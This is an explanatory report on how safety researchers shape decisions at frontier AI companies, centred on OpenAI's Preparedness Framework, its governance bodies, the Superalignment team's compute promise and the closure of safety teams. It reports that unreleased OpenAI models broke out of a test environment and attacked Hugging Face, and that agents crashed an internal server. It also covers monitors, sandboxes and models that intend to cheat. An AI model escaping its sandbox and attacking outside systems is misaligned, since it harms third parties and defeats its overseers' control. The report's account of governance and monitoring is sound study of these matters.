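# What safety researchers have changed inside frontier AI companies, and where they were overruled

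## Who decides inside an AI company, and how can safety researchers influence it?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They employ safety researchers, whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the harm a model could do. That harm could be catastrophic. For example, a model might help a novice make a biological weapon, or act against its developers in ways they cannot stop. Most safety researchers belong to a safety team, which can usually advise but not decide. Executives make the decisions, and they are also responsible for revenue and the company's competitive position. Safety researchers' influence therefore depends on how well they persuade those executives and how far the company's rules require the executives to listen.

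### What safety teams do

Alignment researchers try to make a model pursue what its developers and users intend. One branch of the field, interpretability, explains a model's behaviour from its internal computations. Another studies a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it acts, which people or other models can check for signs of trouble. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that intends to cheat, which is easier to monitor if it writes the intention down.

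Other teams test for dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules on severe risks, testers run automated tests on every model covered. The company can follow these with slower "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attacks by human experts. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker may find a way round refusals. They treat the result as a lower bound, since better tools may later draw more ability out of the same model. The tests have force because reaching a set level of dangerous ability, called a capability threshold, triggers a duty. OpenAI has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and Critical if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one.

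Safeguards teams build the defences that a model needs once it passes a threshold. To guard against malicious users, they train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its traffic for suspicious ones, or limit access to vetted customers. To guard against a model that itself misbehaves, they can have a second model monitor its actions, require human approval for some steps, or confine it to a sandbox, a sealed computing environment. Policy staff write the rules that connect test results to safeguards. The main product of this work is the scaling policy, a company's published rules on which safeguards it must have before it trains or releases models with given dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's scaling policy is called the Preparedness Framework.

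### Training, internal use and release

All this work bears on three decisions: whether to train a model or keep training it, whether to let the company's own staff use it, and whether to release it. In the same order, OpenAI's account of November 2026 describes staff training and testing a model in sandboxes, then employees using it for practical work, and then outside customers getting it. OpenAI writes that a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

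OpenAI's 2025 framework has more extensive rules for releasing a model than for using it internally, and the least extensive for training it. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. Before large-scale internal use, OpenAI asks for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour only if the High capability is in cybersecurity. During development, a High model needs security controls. The full requirement for safeguards begins at the Critical level, where OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

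That ordering looked reasonable while the main worry was what customers might do with a model. It looked worse after July 2026, when OpenAI models that nobody had yet decided to release broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. That September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally the documentation would amount to a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation, but OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify it.

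### Who has the final say

At OpenAI, deployment decisions formally go through the Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders from several departments. The group receives one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose different conditions. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Altman or his designee also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and controls the resources for carrying out the framework. Either can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster".

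The group's position is weak, but it has some influence. It approves the descriptions of how severe harm could occur, decides unclear cases about which models the framework covers, and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI also commits to documenting the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. If an executive overrules the group, employees can therefore ask what it recommended.

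The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can demand information, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different course. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which oversees the company. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, did not change these arrangements and refers readers to the 2025 framework for decisions on deployment.

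Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the restructuring, says the committee effectively has a right of approval, including the power to halt a release. The group also points out that OpenAI has not published the contract language defining this right, that the committee's members serve part-time, and that there is no public evidence that they have dedicated staff. The right is of little use if members learn of a problem late. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had previously worked at OpenAI, joined the committee in September 2026. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that he did not mean his joining as an endorsement or a criticism of the company's practices.

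It is unclear how closely OpenAI still follows the 2025 procedure. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. In its November account, OpenAI says determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, so some determinations may not reach either body.

Anthropic divides authority differently. In an earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it committed to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report breaches. In March 2026 it published a revised reporting procedure with more channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible breaches.

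Anthropic's governance is unusual in including the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. When Anthropic presented the Trust in 2023, it planned for the trustees to elect a majority of the board within four years. The trustees' part in decisions about risk has since grown through new powers to inspect. According to the change log of Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026), the Trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports since April 2026, must approve the choice of reviewers, and receives regular briefings.

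Anthropic's board and the Trust can each refuse to let the company go ahead in one special case. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that both must approve when the company's argument for going ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk that its model adds to what other developers' models already pose. GovAI presents this as an addition to the normal procedure. This implies that management, headed by the chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the ordinary decisions.

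Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, puts such questions to internal review councils.

Formal rights like these matter only when someone recognises that there is a decision to make. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI staff made several choices that would not show up on a chart of the company's committees. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June responders connected suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that stopping it was not required. On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server; the company patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later. It is not public whether the board committee heard about any of this at the time. A safety researcher who took part in the discussion on 27 June might have had more influence than the whole advisory group, but there would be almost no record of it.

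### Four kinds of influence

Persuasion is hard to observe, so it helps to look for its results. Four of them leave evidence that an outsider can check.

A company may change its plans for a model by delaying, restricting, retraining or dropping it. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026, saying it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

Safety staff may also win resources, meaning people, money and above all compute (the computing power used to train, study and run models). In August 2026 OpenAI introduced monitoring that samples every token (the fragments of text that a model processes) and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the added compute at roughly 20%. OpenAI made the monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. It is not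 public who argued for this use of compute. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI names two developments behind its concern. One is the Hugging Face attack, and the other, which is the kind of finding capability testers are there to produce, is early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

A third result is a rule that binds later decisions. One reason to want such rules is that they can stay in force after the people who wrote them no longer work at the company. By November 2026 OpenAI counted safety cases among its new processes. Jasmine Wang, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026, had co-led its safety-case program, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni.

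The last form of influence is a method that the company adopts. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards the answers that people prefer. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli* names Christiano among the researchers who developed it and describes it as one of the building blocks of the assistants that millions now use. This form of influence is the easiest to document but the hardest to interpret. RLHF also makes a better product, and a company might have adopted it for that reason alone.

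The same doubt applies to the other three. The fact that a change followed safety staff's work for it does not by itself establish counterfactual influence, the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without them.

### What the evidence can show

Company documents are the best source for formal powers, dates and stated reasons, but they are poor evidence that anyone followed the procedures, and the company chooses what goes into them. An admission against the company's interest deserves more weight than praise of its own safeguards. OpenAI, for example, had nothing to gain by inventing its admission that its chain-of-thought monitors had not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. In a 2024 review of its policy's first year, Anthropic listed several failures to meet the letter of the policy, including one set of evaluations finished three days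 late and others that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. That admission is useful, but the judgment that these lapses posed minimal risk is Anthropic's own.

Court records can reveal what a company would not have volunteered. At the trial of Elon Musk's suit against Altman, Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. He said its requests for more information had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that it had met no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, adds that the public does not know when or why the committee acted. Testimony is stronger evidence than a press statement because lying in court carries legal risk, but Kolter was describing the effectiveness of a committee he chairs. A complaint is weaker evidence than testimony because it contains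 accusations that a court has not yet tested. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents of "loss of control" and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports.

Internal disputes often become public only through unnamed sources in the press, because employees who speak openly could lose their jobs. Readers cannot judge how much a source saw or what the source wanted, and companies often dispute the reports in ways that are hard to check. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI replied that the team remained (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Both statements could be true, since a company can move much of a team's work elsewhere and still keep the team.

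Former staff can describe, under their own names, meetings that no document mentions. Korbak and colleagues had worked on the problems at issue, and two of them took part in the Hugging Face investigation. But they wrote their letter a week after OpenAI had fired them. In it, they dispute how the company handled the dismissal and acknowledge that other versions of events were circulating. Their account of their work is good evidence, but they are one party to a dispute about why they lost their jobs.

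Even if every one of these sources were accurate, the record would still be lopsided. When a researcher privately talks a manager out of a risky training run, the decision usually goes unannounced, and the company may prefer that competitors and regulators never learn how close it came. When the same researcher resigns in protest, newspapers report it within the day. Companies do publicise successes that flatter them, such as a costly new safeguard or a postponed launch. Kolter's two delays came to light because of a lawsuit. Some defeats also go unreported, because a researcher who loses an argument and stays has good reason to keep quiet. Comparing the number of known delays with the number of known resignations is therefore no way to estimate how often safety staff prevail.

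Outside assessors could fill part of the gap. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to examine its models and safeguards from within. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. Under the conditions Apollo disclosed, which he quotes, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Most evidence of quiet influence would come from conversations with employees, and Apollo may publish what it learns from these only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

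## What happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team and its promised computing power?

OpenAI created the Superalignment research team in July 2023 to find ways to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company gave it two senior leaders, a four-year deadline and a public promise of computing power. Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. Safety researchers seldom get public promises of resources, so this case is a good test of whether a company will keep such a promise once executives have other uses for the chips.

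### The plan of July 2023

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They set out their plan in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), where they wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction. They admitted that they had no way of steering such a system. Leike tweeted that most of the company's previous alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

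Sutskever and Leike expected RLHF to fail at this task, because people who cannot follow a model's answers cannot reliably reward the right ones. They planned to build an "automated alignment researcher", an AI system that would do alignment research about as well as a human researcher. OpenAI could then run it on vast amounts of compute and use its work to align more powerful systems step by step.

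The team planned to train the automated researcher by using AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and by studying how a model generalises from tasks people can check to tasks they cannot. They would validate it by automating the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in the model's internal computations. Finally, they would deliberately train misaligned models and check whether their techniques detected them.

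The plan was circular, because OpenAI would have to trust the automated researcher before it could rely on its research into whether models can be trusted. The deliberately misaligned models were meant to help by exposing tests that failed to detect them, but a test that detected them all could still miss an unfamiliar kind of misalignment.

The goal was to solve the core technical problems in four years, by mid-2027. Sutskever and Leike called this incredibly ambitious and did not guarantee success. They also required any solution to come with evidence and arguments that would convince other machine learning and safety researchers.

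Leike's earlier team at OpenAI had already listed AI that does alignment research as one of its three lines of work, but the Superalignment plan called for doing this on a larger scale. The plan therefore depended on the promised computing power. Without much of it, a team could test methods on existing models but could not use AI to do alignment research at the planned scale.

### What "20%" meant

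In its announcement of the Superalignment team, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence. At the top of the announcement, OpenAI introduced the team and immediately gave a shorter version of the promise, which left out the four-year period and committed the compute to "this effort".

The words "secured to date" limit the promise to compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so acquiring more chips later would not increase the amount promised. It is less clear whether "secured" covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, which could have made that amount much larger. Journalists interpreted the promise differently. The South China Morning Post took it as a fifth of the compute that OpenAI had secured over the next four years, while Fortune (2024) described it as 20% of the company's existing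 resources. Leike tweeted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", without mentioning a date.

Kahn (2024), in the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a source who said that there were never clear metrics for calculating the 20%. The team was not told whether it would get 20% each year for four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years with most of the compute arriving in the fourth.

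The team's share of OpenAI's compute depends heavily on how the promise is read. Suppose that OpenAI's total compute triples every year after July 2023, a rate chosen for easy arithmetic and not as an estimate of the company's growth. If it started with 100 units, it would have 300 a year later, then 900, then 2,700. A team that received 5 units each year would have 5% of the total at the start and about 0.19% after three years. The table gives the team's share under each reading.

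| Reading of the promise | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of whatever OpenAI has at the time | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.74% |
| 5% of the July 2023 amount, every year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.56% | 0.19% |
| 1% of the July 2023 amount for three years, then 17% | 1% | 0.33% | 0.11% | 0.63% |

Over the four years, a fifth of OpenAI's growing total would be 800 units, while 5% of the July 2023 amount each year would add up to 20. A reader who took the headline promise literally could expect forty times as much compute as OpenAI would have to provide under the 5% reading.

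It was also unclear who would receive the compute. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but pledged the compute to the alignment problem, and said it expected many teams to contribute, including by scaling new methods up to deployment. Under that wording, the company could count compute that other groups used for alignment. It is unclear whether that would include ordinary RLHF, which is also a form of alignment but which OpenAI needed for its products anyway.

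Sutskever and Leike, who signed the announcement, had reason to want as much compute as possible, and its vagueness doesn't mean they intended a loophole. But they had obtained a percentage without an agreed amount, schedule or method of counting, and they would have to argue about all three later with the executives who controlled the chips.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

The team published its best-known result in December 2023. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when a supervisor is less capable than the model it supervises. Their example was a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no person could reliably check for safety or even for whether it did what the user asked. Because no such model existed yet, they used a small AI model in place of the human and a large one in place of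 the superhuman system.

Their procedure was simple. They first trained a small model on correct answers to a task, then had it label fresh examples, making mistakes as it went. Next they trained a large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with a perfect teacher. They measured success by the share of the gap between the small model and the well-taught large one that the large model closed despite its bad teacher:

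performance gap recovered = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right, and the large one gets 90% after learning from correct answers. If the large model gets 75% after learning from the small model's labels, it has recovered half the gap, a score of 0.5. A score of 0 would mean it did no better than the small model, and a score of 1 would mean it did as well as it does after learning from correct answers.

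The score might never rise above 0, because the training rewards the large model for agreeing with its teacher even when the teacher is wrong. Burns and colleagues hoped for a higher score because a large model has already learned a great deal from its original training text. The weak teacher may only need to show it which task to do.

The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much compute as the smallest. On 22 language tasks covering subjects such as ethics and common-sense reasoning, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when taught by a model at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker system from 2019. The team then changed the training to also reward the large model for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the typical recovery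 from about 25% of the gap to nearly 80%.

Results on chess puzzles were more mixed. Students recovered almost nothing from the smallest teachers, but could recover over 40% when the difference in size was small. Training in steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, improved the results. This was encouraging for Sutskever and Leike's plan, which also involved aligning a succession of increasingly capable systems. However, the same method brought only small gains on language tasks and none on the remaining task.

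That remaining task was the one closest to OpenAI's business. The team used data from ChatGPT's training to teach models which of two answers people would prefer, a step RLHF depends on. The large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. OpenAI relied on RLHF for its main product, so this conclusion was against its commercial interest, which is a reason to give it some credence.

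They also found that when the gap between teacher and student was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it began to copy its teacher's errors, sometimes before the first pass through the training examples was complete. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have recovered a further 15 percentage points of the gap. But finding that moment required the correct answers, which nobody would have in the case the team cared about.

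Kahn overstates the paper's findings by describing it as an account of getting a weaker model to control a stronger one. The experiments measured accuracy on set tasks, and Burns and colleagues pointed out two important ways in which a superhuman system might differ from the models tested. A future system will probably be very good at predicting what humans think, so it could easily learn to give the answer a human would give instead of the true one, whereas GPT-4 may be much less able to predict a smaller model's mistakes. GPT-4's original training data also included human answers to many similar questions, which may have made its knowledge unusually easy to bring out, and no such answers exist for problems beyond human ability.

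The authors, who included Sutskever and Leike, called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them, so the paper is poor evidence that the team changed OpenAI's products. Its effect on research is clearer, because the team published its code and others could repeat the experiments with whatever pair of models they could afford. Work on the question continued after the team was gone. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on how well the student can do, and traces them mainly to the quality of the teacher and the training objective. It recommends a teacher whose confidence matches how often it is right, and warns against training the student for too long. If those results apply to people supervising a superhuman system, those people will still need to be fairly good supervisors.

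OpenAI's nonprofit also funded research outside the company. It gave the University of California, Berkeley, a $950,000 grant for superalignment research, according to tax data for 2024 in Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The grant was about an eighth of the $7.6 million that the nonprofit gave away that year. Such grants are useful to academics but don't replace access to a frontier company's chips.

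### Refused requests for chips

OpenAI divided its compute among teams and revised the budget every quarter. Researchers who needed more between revisions could apply for "flex" compute, an extra allowance of GPUs, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. A half-dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Kahn that the regular budget gave the team far less than 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and that senior managers routinely turned down its requests for flex compute. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

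Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs or for shares that OpenAI's exit agreements put at risk. Some may also have had their own grievances. Leike publicly supported their central point when he resigned, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". He did not give a percentage or say that OpenAI had broken its promise, so the claim that the company never came near 20% rests on the anonymous sources.

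They disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said that the team's access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a member of OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Altman and Altman returned within days. Another said that the team had been short of compute from the start. Both accounts could be true if an existing shortage got worse, but they point to different causes. An early shortage suggests that OpenAI announced the 20% without setting it aside, while a decline after November suggests that the team's budget depended on Sutskever's standing with the other executives.

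There is some evidence for the latter. Sutskever never returned to work after Altman's reinstatement, and Kahn's sources said he had no further part in directing the team. They described him as the only member with enough political capital to argue successfully for its compute. OpenAI had publicly promised the compute but had not included it in the quarterly budget, so the team had to keep asking for it.

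This account omits how often other teams' requests were refused. GPUs were scarce, and a company that allocates them every quarter must refuse many requests, including good ones. If product teams were refused just as often, the refusals do not prove that OpenAI's leaders singled out safety research. They are still evidence that OpenAI did not keep its promise, because reserving a share in advance is meant to spare a team from competing for it every few months.

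The shortage's effect on research is harder to judge. One of Kahn's sources said it blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, but Kahn does not say what those ideas were. The weak-to-strong experiments show that the team had access to GPT-4 and enough compute to train it further on many small tasks. Burns and colleagues noted that an advantage of this design was that it did not require expensive models. An automated alignment researcher was a far more expensive project, and ten months would have been a short time to build one even with all the promised chips.

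### The end of the team in May 2024

OpenAI announced on 14 May 2024 that Sutskever was leaving (Metz, 2024, *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*). In a warm farewell, Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that was "both safe and beneficial". AGI usually means an AI system about as capable as a person across most kinds of work.

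Leike resigned the same week and was much more critical. On 17 May he wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for some time, until they reached a "breaking point". He added that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman and Kahn (2024) relay his posts in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, along with a Bloomberg report from the same day that OpenAI had dissolved the team.

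OpenAI told the roughly 25 people who remained that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company, which it described as folding them into its broader research. The effort to solve superintelligence alignment by 2027 thus lost both its leaders and the only team created for it, more than three years before the deadline.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike in a joint post replying to him and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". The passages Kahn quotes don't address the 20% or the refused requests. He reads the post as a shift away from theoretical work on how to make much more powerful models safe and towards testing the models OpenAI was developing at the time.

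There is a case for that change. Researchers who work alongside the people training the next model can study it early, and their findings are more likely to reach someone who can act on them. A separate team may produce papers that nobody building a product reads. Holmes took a partly favourable view of the reorganisation two weeks later in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*.

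The Superalignment team, however, existed to study models that OpenAI had not built yet. A research group with a launch approaching will naturally put the current model first and keep postponing work on problems that may arise in several years. Once the researchers had joined other groups, it also became much harder to find out how much compute the long-term work received, because there was no longer a separate team with its own budget that its members could complain about.

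Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI and Sutskever's former teacher, gave a blunter explanation. He told Bloomberg that people interested in safety, like Sutskever, had wanted significant resources for it, while people interested in profits, like Altman, had not (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Hinton did not work at OpenAI, and his opinion adds little to what the people who asked for the chips had reported.

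### What came out in 2025 and 2026

Sutskever gave his own account in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure*, he described a breakdown of trust inside the company but said he left because he had "a big new vision". He then started his own company, Safe Superintelligence. Leike's reasons for leaving should therefore not be attributed to both men, although Sutskever had been away from the team for months by the time he left and may have had little to say about its last requests for chips.

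When the case came to trial in 2026, Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, testified about the team's closure. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she had watched OpenAI shift its focus from research towards commercial products. Under cross-examination she accepted that the company needed computing power to develop products, but said that this was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". She gave no figure for the Superalignment team's share of computing power. According to the newspaper's summary, Campbell learned only at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would disband both the Superalignment team and her own. That is hard to reconcile with the reports published in May 2024, which are better evidence for the date because they were written as the events happened.

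KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reports that the jury sided with OpenAI. Musk had claimed that Altman and Brockman abandoned a charitable mission to enrich insiders. The verdict doesn't show whether Leike's team got the computing power it was promised.

In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz finally reported how much computing power the team had received, in a New Yorker investigation of Altman. According to the newsletter Tech Brew, they found that the team got around 1% to 2% of the compute, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) says their material included memos compiled by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who now heads Anthropic. Altman told the magazine that his "vibes don't match a lot of the traditional AI-safety stuff", and said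 that OpenAI would still run safety projects, "or at least safety-adjacent projects".

The figure matches what Kahn's sources had said two years earlier, but it may not be independent confirmation, since some of the same people could have spoken to both publications. The age of the hardware makes the shortfall worse. Old chips do less work than new ones, so a share counted in chips would overstate how much computation the team could do.

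Whether 1% to 2% broke the promise depends on the questions OpenAI left open in 2023. It was far less than a fifth of the company's compute, which many readers understood OpenAI to be offering. It was also well below 20% of the July 2023 amount each year. If total compute was tripling annually, as in the illustration above, 20% of the July 2023 amount would still have been about 8% of the total when the team closed in May 2024. If the team was owed only 5% of the July 2023 amount each year, its share would have shrunk to about 2% of the total by then, under the same assumption. A team with 2% could therefore have barely been receiving what it was owed in its final weeks, though not in the months before.

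The 1% to 2% figure fits comfortably only with the schedule that Kahn's source mentioned as an extreme possibility, in which the team would receive a small share of the compute over three years and most of it in the fourth. Nobody could have shown that OpenAI was off that schedule until the summer of 2026, but the team lasted less than a year.

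## What became of OpenAI's other safety teams?

After closing Superalignment, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in early 2026. In the summer of 2026 it divided up the work of its Preparedness team, which tests models for catastrophic capabilities. The company and the Financial Times disagree about whether that team still exists. In each case OpenAI moved people to other groups instead of dismissing them, so mainly their colleagues and managers changed.

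| Team | Task | Dates | Leaders | What OpenAI did with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | Advise on how to develop, deploy and govern AGI safely | Until October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Moved its economists to the chief economist and the rest to other teams |
| Mission Alignment | Promote OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit humanity | September 2024 to early 2026 | Joshua Achiam | Moved its seven employees to other teams |
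| Preparedness | Test models for catastrophic risks and plan safeguards | From late 2023; end disputed | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Divided responsibility by subject under the head of safety |

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

After six years at OpenAI, Brundage, a policy researcher, resigned in October 2024 to work independently. By readiness he meant the ability to develop, deploy and govern increasingly capable AI "safely, securely, and beneficially", according to The Obsolete Newsletter, a Substack publication on AI and politics. He said his advice was for executives and the board. OpenAI closed the team as he left. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* reports that the team's economic researchers, led by Pamela Mishkin, moved under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. Brundage helped transfer some other projects to Mission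 Alignment.

The team had not finished its job when Brundage left. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier company was ready for AGI, and he doubted that OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. He said that whether the companies were on track to be ready in time was a separate question.

Altman had announced Achiam as head of Mission Alignment a month earlier, on 25 September. When OpenAI disbanded the team, it gave Achiam the title of "chief futurist", according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, whose author discloses having a boyfriend at Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) and Gizmodo's *Yet Another Safety Leader at OpenAI Has Left* both treat Mission Alignment as the successor to Superalignment. The names are similar, but Mission Alignment's job was to promote the company's mission, while Superalignment's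 was to find technical ways to control superintelligent AI. The closure is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI had given up on technical alignment research a second time. Any projects Achiam had inherited from AGI Readiness did have to move again, within about 16 months. Achiam resigned in July 2026.

Some of the closed teams' work continued. Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's safety committee, testified in May 2026 that about 200 people at the company worked on safety, according to the live-blog entry *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. He named Preparedness among their teams and said other groups were doing some of the research that Superalignment and AGI Readiness had done. The figure shows that OpenAI still had a substantial safety staff after the closures, but it includes people who build everyday guardrails or write the rules for how models should behave, so it is unclear how many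 worked on catastrophic risks.

### Preparedness and its changing leadership

Preparedness was more closely tied to launches than either of the other teams, because its test results help determine which safeguards a model needs under the Preparedness Framework. Its early work covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set up the team.

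In July 2024 OpenAI moved Mądry to research on reasoning. It told employees that he would have a "bigger role within the research organization", but a person who saw the announcement told The Information that the new job looked much less prominent than his old one. A former senior employee, speaking anonymously, later told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". If this one person's opinion is right, the team lost much of its influence when he moved, even though its formal duties stayed the same.

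Joaquin Quiñonero Candela replaced him, while Tejal Patwardhan managed the team day to day. In spring 2025 Candela left the post to become what he called an "intern" on a healthcare team, and announced the move about three weeks later. A spokesperson then told Obsolete that OpenAI had spread preparedness work across several teams. The Safety Advisory Group, chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, now handled governance. More than a year after the spokesperson's statement, the Financial Times reported that the preparedness team was gone.

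OpenAI advertised for a new head of preparedness in December 2025, eight months after Candela's announcement, with base pay of up to $555,000 a year. *OpenAI fills safety job listed at $555,000 with hire from rival Anthropic* (Tang, 2026) reports that the company hired Dylan Scandinaro from a safety team at Anthropic. Altman called him "by far the best candidate" he had met and said the two would work closely on changes needed "across our entire company", according to Mint's *Things to move fast*. Scandinaro warned of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm" from AI and said there was little time to prevent it, and about six months later he no longer held the job.

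The leadership of safety systems, whose work included preparedness testing, also changed. Lilian Weng left as its head in late 2024. Her successor, Johannes Heidecke, who had joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst, told staff in July 2026 that he was leaving the company. The company's Safety and Security Committee had similar turnover. Mądry, Weng and three other senior staff had joined it alongside board members in May 2024. Obsolete found that by April 2025 only two of those five staff members were still in the same or similar roles.

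Senior executives outside safety also left their jobs in the summer of 2026, including the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and Altman's deputy, Fidji Simo. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quoted a source who described the departures as a long-overdue clearing of underperforming leaders before the company's initial public offering. The turnover is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI singled out safety. But OpenAI had three heads of preparedness in under three years, which left them little time to learn the work and win the trust of executives.

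### The dispute over July 2026

OpenAI changed its safety organisation twice that month, if the Financial Times is right. The earlier change is undisputed. In a memo that Wired reported on 10 July, chief research officer Mark Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who went from vice president of research and head of alignment to vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over from Heidecke as interim head of safety systems and reported to Glaese, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).

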